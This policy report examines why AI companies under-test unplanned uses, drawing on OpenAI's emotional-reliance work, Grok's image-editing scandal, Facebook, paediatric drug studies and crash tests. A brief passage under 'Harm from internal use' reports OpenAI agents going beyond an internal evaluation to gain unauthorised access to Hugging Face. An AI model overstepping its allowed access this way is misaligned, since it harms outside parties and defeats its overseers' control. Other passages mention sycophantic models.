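OpenAI stated that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, did better at avoiding unhealthy reliance and gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies. The October version then scored 47 points higher on emotional reliance and 65 points higher on mental health. Scores in ten older categories that OpenAI reported changed far less, from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 13, though some of these also had plenty of room to improve. The score for threatening harassment, for example, rose only from 65% to 71%.

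The new tests deliberately targeted weak spots, but gains this large within seven weeks suggest that much of the earlier weakness came from a lack of attention, since OpenAI evidently had the means to reduce it.

The next release tested the promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) states that GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August version. Early A/B test measurements also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence because bad answers are rare. OpenAI launched the model and continued to investigate.

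That decision was defensible, because the measured decline was small and may have been due to chance. But the addendum does not give a score that would have stopped the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new tests can block a release or only inform it. A month later, the next model scored higher on tests covering self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

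### An earlier warning from Replika

In 2020, five years before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI encountered emotional reliance among users of Replika, another company's companion app that ran on an OpenAI language model. Its use grew during the pandemic, and many people fell in love with their companions. Adler recalled distressed users writing that they needed the app to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts.

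Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how an OpenAI model used by Replika handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI staff then debated whether to let Replika keep using the model. Some considered it too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

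OpenAI investigated this new use while it was still fairly small, but removed it instead of making it safer. That left the company without a regular test for emotional reliance when people later brought the same needs to ChatGPT. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her experience is strong evidence that people inside the company knew of the risk, but it does not establish that OpenAI could have trained the much weaker models of 2020 to handle these conversations well.

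### Facebook's misinformation work

Facebook is an older example of a company that divided safety work very unevenly between markets. In 2021, the former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021) carried The Washington Post's findings from them, Business Insider summarised figures from The Wall Street Journal, and the NZ Herald also described the documents. All three give figures for 2020, but the figures measure different things.

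| United States | Rest of the world | What the figures measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | Efforts against misinformation | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2.8 million hours | About 0.4 million hours | Time spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content | Business Insider |
| 87% | 13% | Budget for developing algorithms that detect misinformation | NZ Herald |

The hours are split about 87.5% to 12.5%, so the second and third rows may describe the same figure. Whether that figure refers to hours or a budget matters, because an algorithm can serve several countries more easily than a reviewer can. On any of the three measures, the United States received five to seven times as much as the rest of the world combined, although most Facebook users lived elsewhere. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, the second row corresponds to about 1,400 full-time workers for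 the United States and 200 for all other countries.

Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever replied that the company had made progress, had native speakers reviewing content in more than 70 languages, and had hired more people with knowledge of particular countries. Lever also said the wider findings had been mischaracterised and taken out of context, but did not dispute the 84% figure.

Facebook's priorities also varied by task. Platformer's *The tier list* describes how the company ranked countries for election protection. Facebook put Brazil and India in the top group with the United States and set up "war rooms" to monitor the network there. The 2020 presidential election probably raised the United States' share of the misinformation work that year.

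The split alone does not prove under-investment, but details from particular countries are stronger evidence. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had 5 million users, a company study found translation errors even in the pages explaining how to report hate speech. Correcting a help page costs little, and the errors would also have reduced the number of complaints that could have alerted Facebook to other problems. Its own researchers had rated some of the neglected countries as high-risk, so the company neglected them despite knowing about the risk.

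Business Insider adds that Facebook spent three times as much time on "brand safety", which means keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers dislike. The article does not make clear which hours it is comparing. Advertisers supplied nearly all of Facebook's revenue, so the focus on brand safety fits the prediction that large customers steer safety work towards their own concerns.

### Image editing with Grok

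xAI released Grok Imagine, an image generator for its chatbot Grok, in July 2025. In December it added the editing tools to X, the social network under the same ownership, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph of another person. From 29 December to 8 January, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,000 appeared to show children, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A summary in the OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026) gives a lower total of over a million.

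Little is public about what xAI tested before it released Grok Imagine. The blog Pixel Envy, quoting a Canadian investigation, notes that the company had completed a privacy assessment of its previous image model but did not complete one for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the launch. The law firm MLT Aikins reports in *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization* that the investigators found even this assessment "did not accurately reflect" the risks.

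*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) concludes that the Grok tool launched without proper safeguards. xAI may still have run unpublished tests of the model's behaviour, which a privacy assessment does not cover. The European Commission is investigating whether X submitted a required risk assessment before it deployed Grok's features.

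One of X's existing safeguards did not carry over to image editing with Grok. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, explains that X typically found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones. An image that Grok has just edited is not in the database, so the comparison may not detect it.

xAI also had many warnings. Lawfare describes explicit and non-consensual images from Grok as early as August 2024, and further reports by mid-2025. In June 2025, a public post about the problem received more than 27 million views. Two anonymous sources told The Washington Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities. Another, who worked with the image generator, estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone.

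xAI first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. This reduced the number of people who could use the tool but did not change its behaviour. Five days later, X announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, which DW reported would apply to subscribers too. X also said it would stop users from generating such images where they are illegal. The next day, Matthews (2026) wrote in The Washington Times that some reporters could still make the edits and that a researcher could do so on Grok's separate website.

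By June, xAI and X had added several layers of safeguards and begun searching for harmful images to remove. They also promised the Canadian regulator quarterly reports and independent audits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) records that the companies disagreed with the regulator's conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps. The regulator replied that they had not yet shown that the safeguards worked. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok and that the company immediately fixed faults caused by "adversarial hacking".

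Most of the harm fell on people in the photographs rather than on Grok's users. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. The publicity and a new model may both have contributed to the rise, but xAI did not quickly lose users. The small share of the harm that xAI bore therefore explains this case better than a lack of information does.

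xAI deliberately loosened its rules on sexual content, so Grok is a poor example of an overlooked new use. Former employees described changes that let staff label AI-generated nude images for training. When a company wants a permissive model, more testing helps only if someone has the authority and will to act on the results.

### Harm from internal use

A company can also harm outsiders before a system has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond an internal evaluation and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation.

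### Staff, testing time and priorities

Few sources report how many people work on safety at AI companies or how much time goes into testing. Most of those that do are company statements or anonymous accounts.

| Company | Evidence | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Two or three people on the AI safety team for most of 2025 | Two anonymous people |
| xAI | Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of time spent with Grok | Two anonymous people |
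| xAI | A companion character had instructions to be extremely jealous and possessive of the user | Website code that The Washington Post verified |
| OpenAI | More than 170 clinicians helped with sensitive conversations in 2025 | Company statement |
| OpenAI | A goal of 5% more daily users by the end of 2025 | Four anonymous employees |
| OpenAI | A pause for internal work with Astra that did not meet new safeguards | Company statement |

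The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, so the figure of two or three people excludes X's own safety staff and may exclude others at xAI. Siddiqui and colleagues contrast the xAI team with the dozens of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. xAI was a younger company, but a team that small could hardly have tested image editing, companions and coding separately. X's safety staff also struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. In early December, just as the editing tools were reaching X, three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. xAI did not respond to The Washington Post's detailed questions. After the scandal, it advertised new safety jobs.

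OpenAI's clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI does not say how many hours they worked, but reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. Reading every answer once, at ten minutes each, would take about 300 hours. Writing the guidelines and retraining the model must have taken much longer, but a large AI company can clearly afford a first expert check of a new use.

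There is even less evidence about testing time. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update omits the number of expert testers and the length of the A/B test. It mentions two days of monitoring, but these came after the release, when the public was already using the model.

The growth goal dates from October 2025, the month OpenAI published its work on mental health. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and said that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with the 5% goal. Wong, by contrast, officially describes the aim as "healthy engagement".

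OpenAI was adding tests at the time, and a growth goal does not prove that the company spent less on safety. But the goal gave the product team a number that a warmer chatbot could help it reach. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said colleagues offered to help after he presented his team's work on vulnerable users in June. Staff evidently cared about the problem, so their values alone do not explain why the work came late.

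### Hindsight and missing successes

These cases over-represent failure because reporters and regulators investigate disasters, while a company that catches a fault before release has little reason to announce it. Four or five cases therefore cannot show how often companies neglect new uses. The sources are also selective. Haugen chose which documents to take, former employees may have grievances, and employees who speak with a company's approval have reasons to defend it.

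Hindsight also makes vague warnings look clear. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, of which five are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about four of the five. An investigator who studies only the failures will conclude that the company ignored obvious warnings. But if testers also feel uneasy about 19 of the 95 harmless updates, only four of the 23 warnings are correct, or about 17%. When OpenAI's managers heard that HH felt slightly off, they may have remembered many similar remarks about updates that proved harmless.

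The company may still have been wrong to launch. If it held back every update that testers had doubts about, and further checks caught every harmful one among them, it would hold back about six updates for each harmful one it caught. This would be worthwhile if a harmful update does more than six times as much damage as a delay does, which is likely for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The uneasy testers could also have had someone write a short sycophancy test, which would have been less disruptive than a long delay.

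Hindsight is less of a concern when people recorded a warning before the harm occurred. Krueger's 2020 tests, Facebook's internal studies and the public complaints about Grok in mid-2025 were all such warnings. The employees' account of the discussion about HH would also count if OpenAI released the messages.

### New products that companies did test

The best counterexample is dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. OpenAI repeated old tests and wrote new ones before launch, and it published the results even when they reflected badly on the product.

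In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice mode, and some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. That reaction helped prompt the company's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference to their well-being, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused the poor outcomes, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

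The study suggested a wider problem than the one OpenAI had set out to examine, but the launch tests still did not cover emotional reliance when HH appeared in April 2025. For GPT-Live, a later family of voice models, OpenAI developed speech-specific tests with deliberately difficult prompts. The main GPT-Live model scored 0.91 out of 1 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode, and 0.84 on mental health, compared with 0.57.

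Both dots and GPT-Live were planned products, with a team and a launch that gave staff an occasion to ask what could go wrong. Personal advice grew as a use of an existing product, so no launch prompted a review. Planning a product does not ensure that it is safe, as Grok Imagine and the faults that outside testers found in ChatGPT for Teens demonstrate. But a company could require a safety review of any use that, according to its own records, has passed a set number of people.

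## Evidence from medicines and car safety

Case histories seldom show what a company would have done under different incentives. The medicine and car industries provide better evidence, because outsiders changed what they rewarded, required or measured, and public records show how manufacturers responded.

### Children and medicines tested on adults

Doctors in the United States long gave children medicines that manufacturers had tested only on adults, typically setting the dose by the child's weight. Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no information about children on their labels, according to the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines. Companies that expected to sell a drug mainly to adults had little reason to study it in children. In 1994, the FDA encouraged companies to do these studies, but few new ones followed.

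Congress then tried two stronger measures. In 1997, it let a company keep cheaper copies of its drug off the market for another six months if the company completed the studies of children that the FDA requested, whatever the studies found. Congress renewed the offer in 2002 and added ways to fund studies that companies declined to do. In 2003, it required companies applying to sell certain new drugs, or existing drugs for new purposes, to study them in children unless the FDA waived or postponed the requirement.

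*Pediatric Drug Research* (2007), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, covers the first four years after the renewal. Companies accepted 173 of the FDA's 214 requests to study patented drugs. By the end of 2005, companies had earned the reward for 52 drugs, and the studies had led to label changes for 45 of them. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) counts 425 label changes between July 1998 and October 2011. The FDA attributed 54% of these to the mandate, 35% to the reward and 11% to both. More than 1,000 drugs and biological products now have labels with information about children.

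Many of the studies showed that results from adults had been a poor guide to how drugs would work in children. Children aged two to four needed twice as much of the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine per kilogram of body weight as adults did. Lighter children needed less of the arthritis drug leflunomide than doctors had expected. Five studies failed to establish that sumatriptan was safe and effective for children's migraines, and some children who took it had strokes or lost vision. An AI company makes a similar assumption when it relies on its general safety training to protect a new group of users, and it may not know in which direction the assumption is wrong.

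The increase in studies has no control group, but off-patent drugs provide a partial comparison because companies generally could not earn the reward for them. Companies declined 15 of 16 requests to study these drugs, compared with 41 of 214 for patented drugs. This difference is strong evidence that the reward mattered, though it exaggerates the effect. About 80% of all requests began as company proposals, so the FDA was often asking for studies that a company already wanted to do. Companies may also be less interested in older drugs for other reasons.

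### What the reward cost

A reward, *R*, adds to what a company saves by doing safety work (*e × s × H*), so the work pays if the two together exceed its cost, *F*:

*e × s × H + R > F*.

The extra six months apply to all sales of the drug, including sales to adults. *R* therefore depends on how well the drug sells, so it is small for a drug that many children need but few people buy.

Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, estimated the reward for nine drugs. They assumed that companies gave buyers a 10% discount, kept half of the remaining revenue after variable costs such as production, and paid 30% tax. For a drug with yearly sales of *S*, six more months are then worth

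*R = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × S ≈ 0.16 × S*.

The median cost of the studies for one drug was $12.3 million, or about $8.6 million after tax. The table applies these figures to three levels of sales, ignoring the delay between paying for the studies and receiving the reward.

| Yearly US sales | Value of six more months | Gain after paying for the studies |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $7.9 million | −$0.8 million |
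| $200 million | $31.5 million | $22.9 million |
| $1 billion | $157.5 million | $148.9 million |

The real drugs varied even more. A treatment for acid reflux earned its maker a net $508 million. The studies for a bacterial infection drug cost nearly twice as much, but that drug lost $8.9 million. Li and colleagues conclude that the programme overpays for *blockbusters*, drugs with sales of more than $1 billion a year.

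These estimates are probably too high, because they count all sales in the six months as a gain. A company keeps some customers even after cheaper copies arrive. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a company would lose 55% of its sales in the first six months of competition. On that assumption, the sales needed to break even in the example rise from about $55 million a year to $100 million. The nine drugs also included five blockbusters, a much higher proportion than in the programme as a whole.

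Sarpatwari and colleagues estimated that studies of four cancer drugs cost $156 million and that the extra months brought in $1.24 billion in revenue. A larger study by Sinha and colleagues, cited in *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative*, found a median net return of $176 million among 48 drugs. The reward was generous by either estimate, but the least profitable drugs earned little or lost money, so cutting the reward for every drug could have ended studies of those drugs first.

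The reward delays cheaper copies, so patients and insurers pay higher prices for longer. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the programme, cited an FDA estimate that it would cost consumers an extra $14 billion over 20 years. The Pharma Letter's *Child tests will raise US drug bill under 1%* reports the agency's estimate as an increase of less than 1% in the national drug bill. Neither figure accounts for the benefit to children of correct doses and fewer useless treatments.

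### Whether research followed sales or need

The reward could not apply to many of the drugs children used most. A U.S. Senate report on the 2002 renewal cites an FDA analysis of 1994 data, which found that six of the ten drugs most often prescribed to children had no patent left to extend. According to the FDA's *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision*, the agency's 2001 review identified "an inadequate focus on certain important drug categories and age groups".

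Companies' refusals fit the same pattern. FDA officials told GAO that in the early years companies were more likely to study the drugs that had the highest expected return or were easiest to study. Companies declined 29% of the 68 requests for patented drugs that the FDA first issued after the 2002 renewal, compared with 13% under the original programme. Costs had also risen, because companies now had to pay a fee when they submitted results and the FDA sometimes asked for larger studies.

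Public funding did little to fill the gap at first. Of the 41 patented drugs whose makers had declined to study them, the FDA referred nine to a foundation that could pay for studies. By the end of 2005, the foundation had funded no studies of these drugs. Studying the six with cost estimates, including morphine for pain, would have cost $43–45 million in total, while the foundation was raising about $1 million a year for such studies. The reward for the reflux drug alone was more than ten times the cost of studying all six.

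Companies also studied drugs that were not best-sellers. Blockbusters made up 13 of the 59 drugs for which companies submitted studies from 2002 to 2004. After the renewal, companies studied about half of the ten drugs most often prescribed to children. The most studied category was cancer, the leading cause of death from disease among US children aged 1 to 14. Best-selling drugs can also be important for children. The reward therefore seems to have increased research on children in general but left out groups and drugs that offered a low return.

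Newborns are the clearest example of a group that remained neglected. FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress covering 2015 to 2020, states that the two laws had generally not led to much more research on diseases specific to newborns. This is partly because of money and partly because studies of newborns raise difficult medical and ethical questions.

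The same report shows why acceptance rates can mislead. Companies agreed to 92 of the 96 requests that the FDA issued in those five years, but this mainly suggests that the FDA requests studies companies are willing to do. Similarly, an AI company could complete every test on an agreed list that omits the uses most in need of testing.

### What the mandate added

The mandate applies to a new drug regardless of its sales, so it avoids the reward's main bias, which is toward drugs that sell well. The mandate has accounted for most label changes since 2005. But it generally covers only the disease for which the company seeks approval. The reward can support a study of a different disease, as when the FDA asked a company to test a prostate cancer drug on boys with early puberty.

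The mandate can also take effect slowly. The FDA may let a company sell a drug to adults before the studies of children are complete. Companies can then request more time, and the FDA granted about 70% of the requests it decided between 2015 and mid-2020. On average, a drug's label gains information about children about six years after the drug is approved. Some of this delay is justified, because researchers may need safety results from adults before they expose children to a drug.

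Companies also found a way around the requirement to study drugs in children. Drugs for rare diseases were exempt. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a company could use this exemption for a disease that was common in adults by having the FDA classify the disease in children as rare. It could then apply for approval to treat adults without studying children. The FDA later closed this loophole. A mandate for AI companies would also need to define each use carefully, since a company could call a companionship product "entertainment" to avoid a test.

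### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. In 2012, it introduced the *small overlap* test, in which a quarter of the car's width strikes a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a "good" rating afterwards.

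IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's, and the door opened.

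Some of the differences between the two sides had innocent causes. Supports for the steering wheel and pedals can strengthen the driver's side, and in two vehicles the difference was small enough to be normal variation between tests. But the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on each side. Two other models looked symmetrical but protected the passenger less well, probably because the manufacturers used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side.

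IIHS also put the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V through an older test, in which 40% of the car's width strikes the barrier, and both did well on the passenger's side. Countries that drive on the left run this test on the opposite side of the car, so manufacturers that sell worldwide have reason to strengthen both sides. At the time, only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and nobody ran it on both sides. The RAV4 protected passengers badly in that kind of crash.

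This comparison covers only two vehicles, but it is unusually informative because the manufacturer, car and passenger are the same. It is an example of measured work crowding out unmeasured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. It does not prove that the manufacturers were careless, because IIHS had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. That was a sensible way to protect the most people early on, but the gap between the two sides would become harder to defend the longer it lasted.

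### After IIHS rated the passenger's side

IIHS announced in June 2016 that it might rate passenger protection and published the first ratings in October 2017. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that a car would also need a good or acceptable passenger rating to win the institute's highest award for 2018. The table compares the first rated cars with the earlier SUVs.

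| Passenger-side result | Small SUVs, 2014–16 models | Midsize cars, 2017–18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 1 |
| Marginal | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | 1 | 0 |

None of the midsize cars had a poor or marginal structure, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. Five cars had inconsistent airbag protection, the most common remaining problem.

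The improvement is consistent with manufacturers responding to the new test, but the two groups contain different types of vehicle. Some of the midsize cars may have had symmetrical structures before IIHS announced its plans, and 16 months is a short time to redesign a car. The change in ratings is therefore weaker evidence than the difference between the two sides of the RAV4. To measure the rating's effect properly, researchers would have to compare the same models before and after it began.

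### Limits of the comparison with AI

A drug company names the disease it wants to treat when it applies for approval, so the FDA can attach a duty to that application. The provider of a general-purpose AI model has no complete list of uses to submit, so a regulator would need another trigger for such a duty, such as a threshold number of users. It was also obvious that children took medicines and that passengers sat in cars, whereas an AI company may first have to discover that a use exists.

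Outcomes are easier to measure in the older industries too. Engineers can measure how far a barrier pushes into a car, and doctors can measure how quickly a child's body removes a drug. The effects of long-term chatbot use are much harder to measure, so ratings of AI systems may give too much weight to harms that are easy to score.

Test results for cars and drugs stay useful for a long time, because a manufacturer sells the same car design for years and children's bodies do not change between one drug study and the next. People can begin using an AI model in a new way within weeks. If an AI company took six years to test a new use, it would have replaced the model several times before the results arrived. But it can also fix problems much faster than a carmaker, as OpenAI did with sensitive conversations. An AI company that already knows about a problem therefore cannot easily justify the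 long delays that drug and car manufacturers can.

The reward has no close equivalent in AI, because AI companies do not depend on a patent that keeps copies of one product off the market. The example is more useful for deciding how large a reward should be. A government that paid for tests of neglected uses could base the payment on the cost of the work and the number of people it would protect, rather than on total revenue, which would pay the largest companies most, even for tests of little value.

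The crash tests suggest another remedy. An outside evaluator of AI could choose at random which uses to test for each release, just as manufacturers would have had reason to strengthen both sides of their cars if they had not known which side IIHS would strike. Suppose a company has neglected ten of 50 known uses. If the evaluator tests five at random, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them is a neglected use. If the company knows the five in advance, it can prepare for those alone, and it can train a model on a published test far more cheaply than a carmaker can rebuild a frame. Random selection would still miss any use that nobody has noticed, because it would not be on the list.

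## Laws, lawsuits, audits and insurance

Governments have begun to put AI companies under the kinds of pressure that changed the medicine and car industries. Some measures make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Others make tests cheaper, punish companies that skip them, or uncover problems that companies had not noticed. Most of these measures are less than two years old, so there is much more evidence about which uses they cover than about whether they work.

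A duty to test adds a possible fine to the company's calculation. If *p* is the chance that a regulator catches a company that skipped the work, and *D* is the fine, the work pays when

*e × s × H + p × D > F*.

In the earlier example of a new use, the work costs $5 million and saves the company $1 million, so the company gains from doing it only if the expected fine for skipping it exceeds $4 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for most violations, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Even if the company expected to pay only a tenth of that, a 3% chance of a fine would be enough. The bigger problem is that a regulator cannot fine a company for neglecting a use that no rule covers.

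The table shows how six sets of rules apply to a general chatbot that some people use for companionship.

| Rules | Apply from | What brings a system under them | The chatbot in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | A listed purpose, or a safety role in a regulated product | Not covered |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | The model's general abilities | Covered, mainly for large-scale dangers |
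| EU ban on "nudification" | December 2026 | An intended or foreseeable result | Covered only for sexual images |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Computing power used in training | Covered only for catastrophes |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | The ability to meet social needs | Covered |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | The same ability, with child users | Covered for children |

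### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on makers of *high-risk* systems, who must manage risks, test the systems, document the results and keep monitoring the systems. The Act's list of high-risk areas, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Emotional support and advice about private life are not on the list, although a therapy app may come under the rules for medical devices. *Catastrophic Liability* explains that whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended uses and predictable misuses. A company therefore does not take on these duties merely because people start asking its chatbot for advice about their marriages.

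These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed areas, and in August 2027 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected. This is a fair reason for the delay, since companies cannot prepare efficiently before they know what they will be tested on.

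But the delay increases the number of high-risk systems that will remain exempt after the duties begin. Except for those intended for public authorities, systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A product whose design stays the same remains exempt even if people start using it differently.

The amendment also covers what companies must share with each other. A firm that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal duties, and the original company must tell it about known failures and give it access for testing. The original company is exempt from this obligation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore allow the company to withhold information about uses it did not plan for. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk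 system must still agree in writing what information and help they will provide.

### Duties that follow a model's abilities

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whatever the models are for.

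These duties cover unplanned uses in principle, but most of the attention goes to a few extreme dangers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models names four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must also look for other systemic risks. A company could decide that emotional reliance among hundreds of millions of users is one of them, but the code leaves much of that judgement to the company.

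A simpler rule applies to chatbots in every use. From 2 August 2026, chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This costs little and does not require anyone to predict new uses, but it protects only people who would otherwise be deceived, and Replika's users fell in love with companions they knew were software.

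SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, also focuses on extreme dangers. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, none would count, because each would be a separate incident.

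SB 53 helps more with internal use, which outsiders rarely see. Large developers must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk they find from using their own models internally, according to the California Legislature's official digest. They must also publish the languages each model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Outsiders can compare the supported languages with those in the published safety tests and ask about any difference. However, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

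Companies had begun some of this work before they had to. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary. Some of these companies may have been preparing for the new laws, so the frameworks are weak evidence about whether the laws had an effect.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the AI Act did not mention sexual deepfakes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that EU governments added a ban in March 2026, after Grok users had digitally undressed strangers on X. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, almost a year after xAI brought its image-editing tools to X. That is fast for legislation, but Grok had produced millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks.

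The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose. It also may not sell one if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the problem. The company must also correct misuse that people report, so its duty continues after release. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) describes how the Grok case strengthened the argument for such continuous monitoring.

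Under this rule, xAI could not have defended itself by pointing out that it had built a general image editor. People had complained publicly about explicit Grok images since 2024, so the outcome was foreseeable.

The amendment also makes some tests easier. Testing whether a system produces sexual images of children may itself be illegal, but the ban allows such tests where national law provides a defence. Another change lets companies process sensitive personal data to look for bias in any AI system, under strict conditions, but does not require them to look for bias. The Act previously allowed such processing only for high-risk systems.

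There is no evidence yet of the ban's effects because it is so new. But in January X promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal, which suggests that legal limits matter to the company.

### Named uses and foreseeable uses

If a law lists the uses it covers, a company can tell in advance whether it has a duty, and a regulator can publish a suitable test for each use. But the list omits uses that lawmakers have not yet noticed. A rule about foreseeable outcomes can cover a use from the day there is evidence of it. However, companies can't be sure in advance what such a rule requires, because a regulator or court decides afterwards what was foreseeable, and a cautious company may block harmless requests.

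The nudification ban reduces this uncertainty by naming the harm without specifying the use. Lawmakers could treat encouragement of suicide the same way, by requiring adequate safeguards in any product for which it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, whether the company calls the product a companion, a tutor or a game. This would work less well for emotional dependence, because experts disagree about when it becomes harmful and have no agreed test for it.

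### California's companion-chatbot laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition should cover ChatGPT as well as apps sold for companionship. The law exempts business tools only if they are used for nothing else.

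Companies must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the procedure. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. An early version of the bill required outside audits, but according to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced them with self-reporting and some supporters withdrew.

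The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. A chatbot that refers 90% of a million people in crisis makes 900,000 referrals, while one that refers only half of two million makes a million. Companies would also have to estimate how many people in crisis their chatbots failed to refer before anyone could tell which chatbot was safer.

Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens suggest that a legally required procedure does not ensure good results. SB 243 was in force throughout the tests, but ChatGPT's responses to prompts about suicide and self-harm named a crisis hotline less often after ChatGPT for Teens launched than before. Some of these prompts may not have triggered the legal duty. A better check of the law would be to count how many more of the companion services that Brewster and colleagues studied in 2025 now have a published policy on self-harm.

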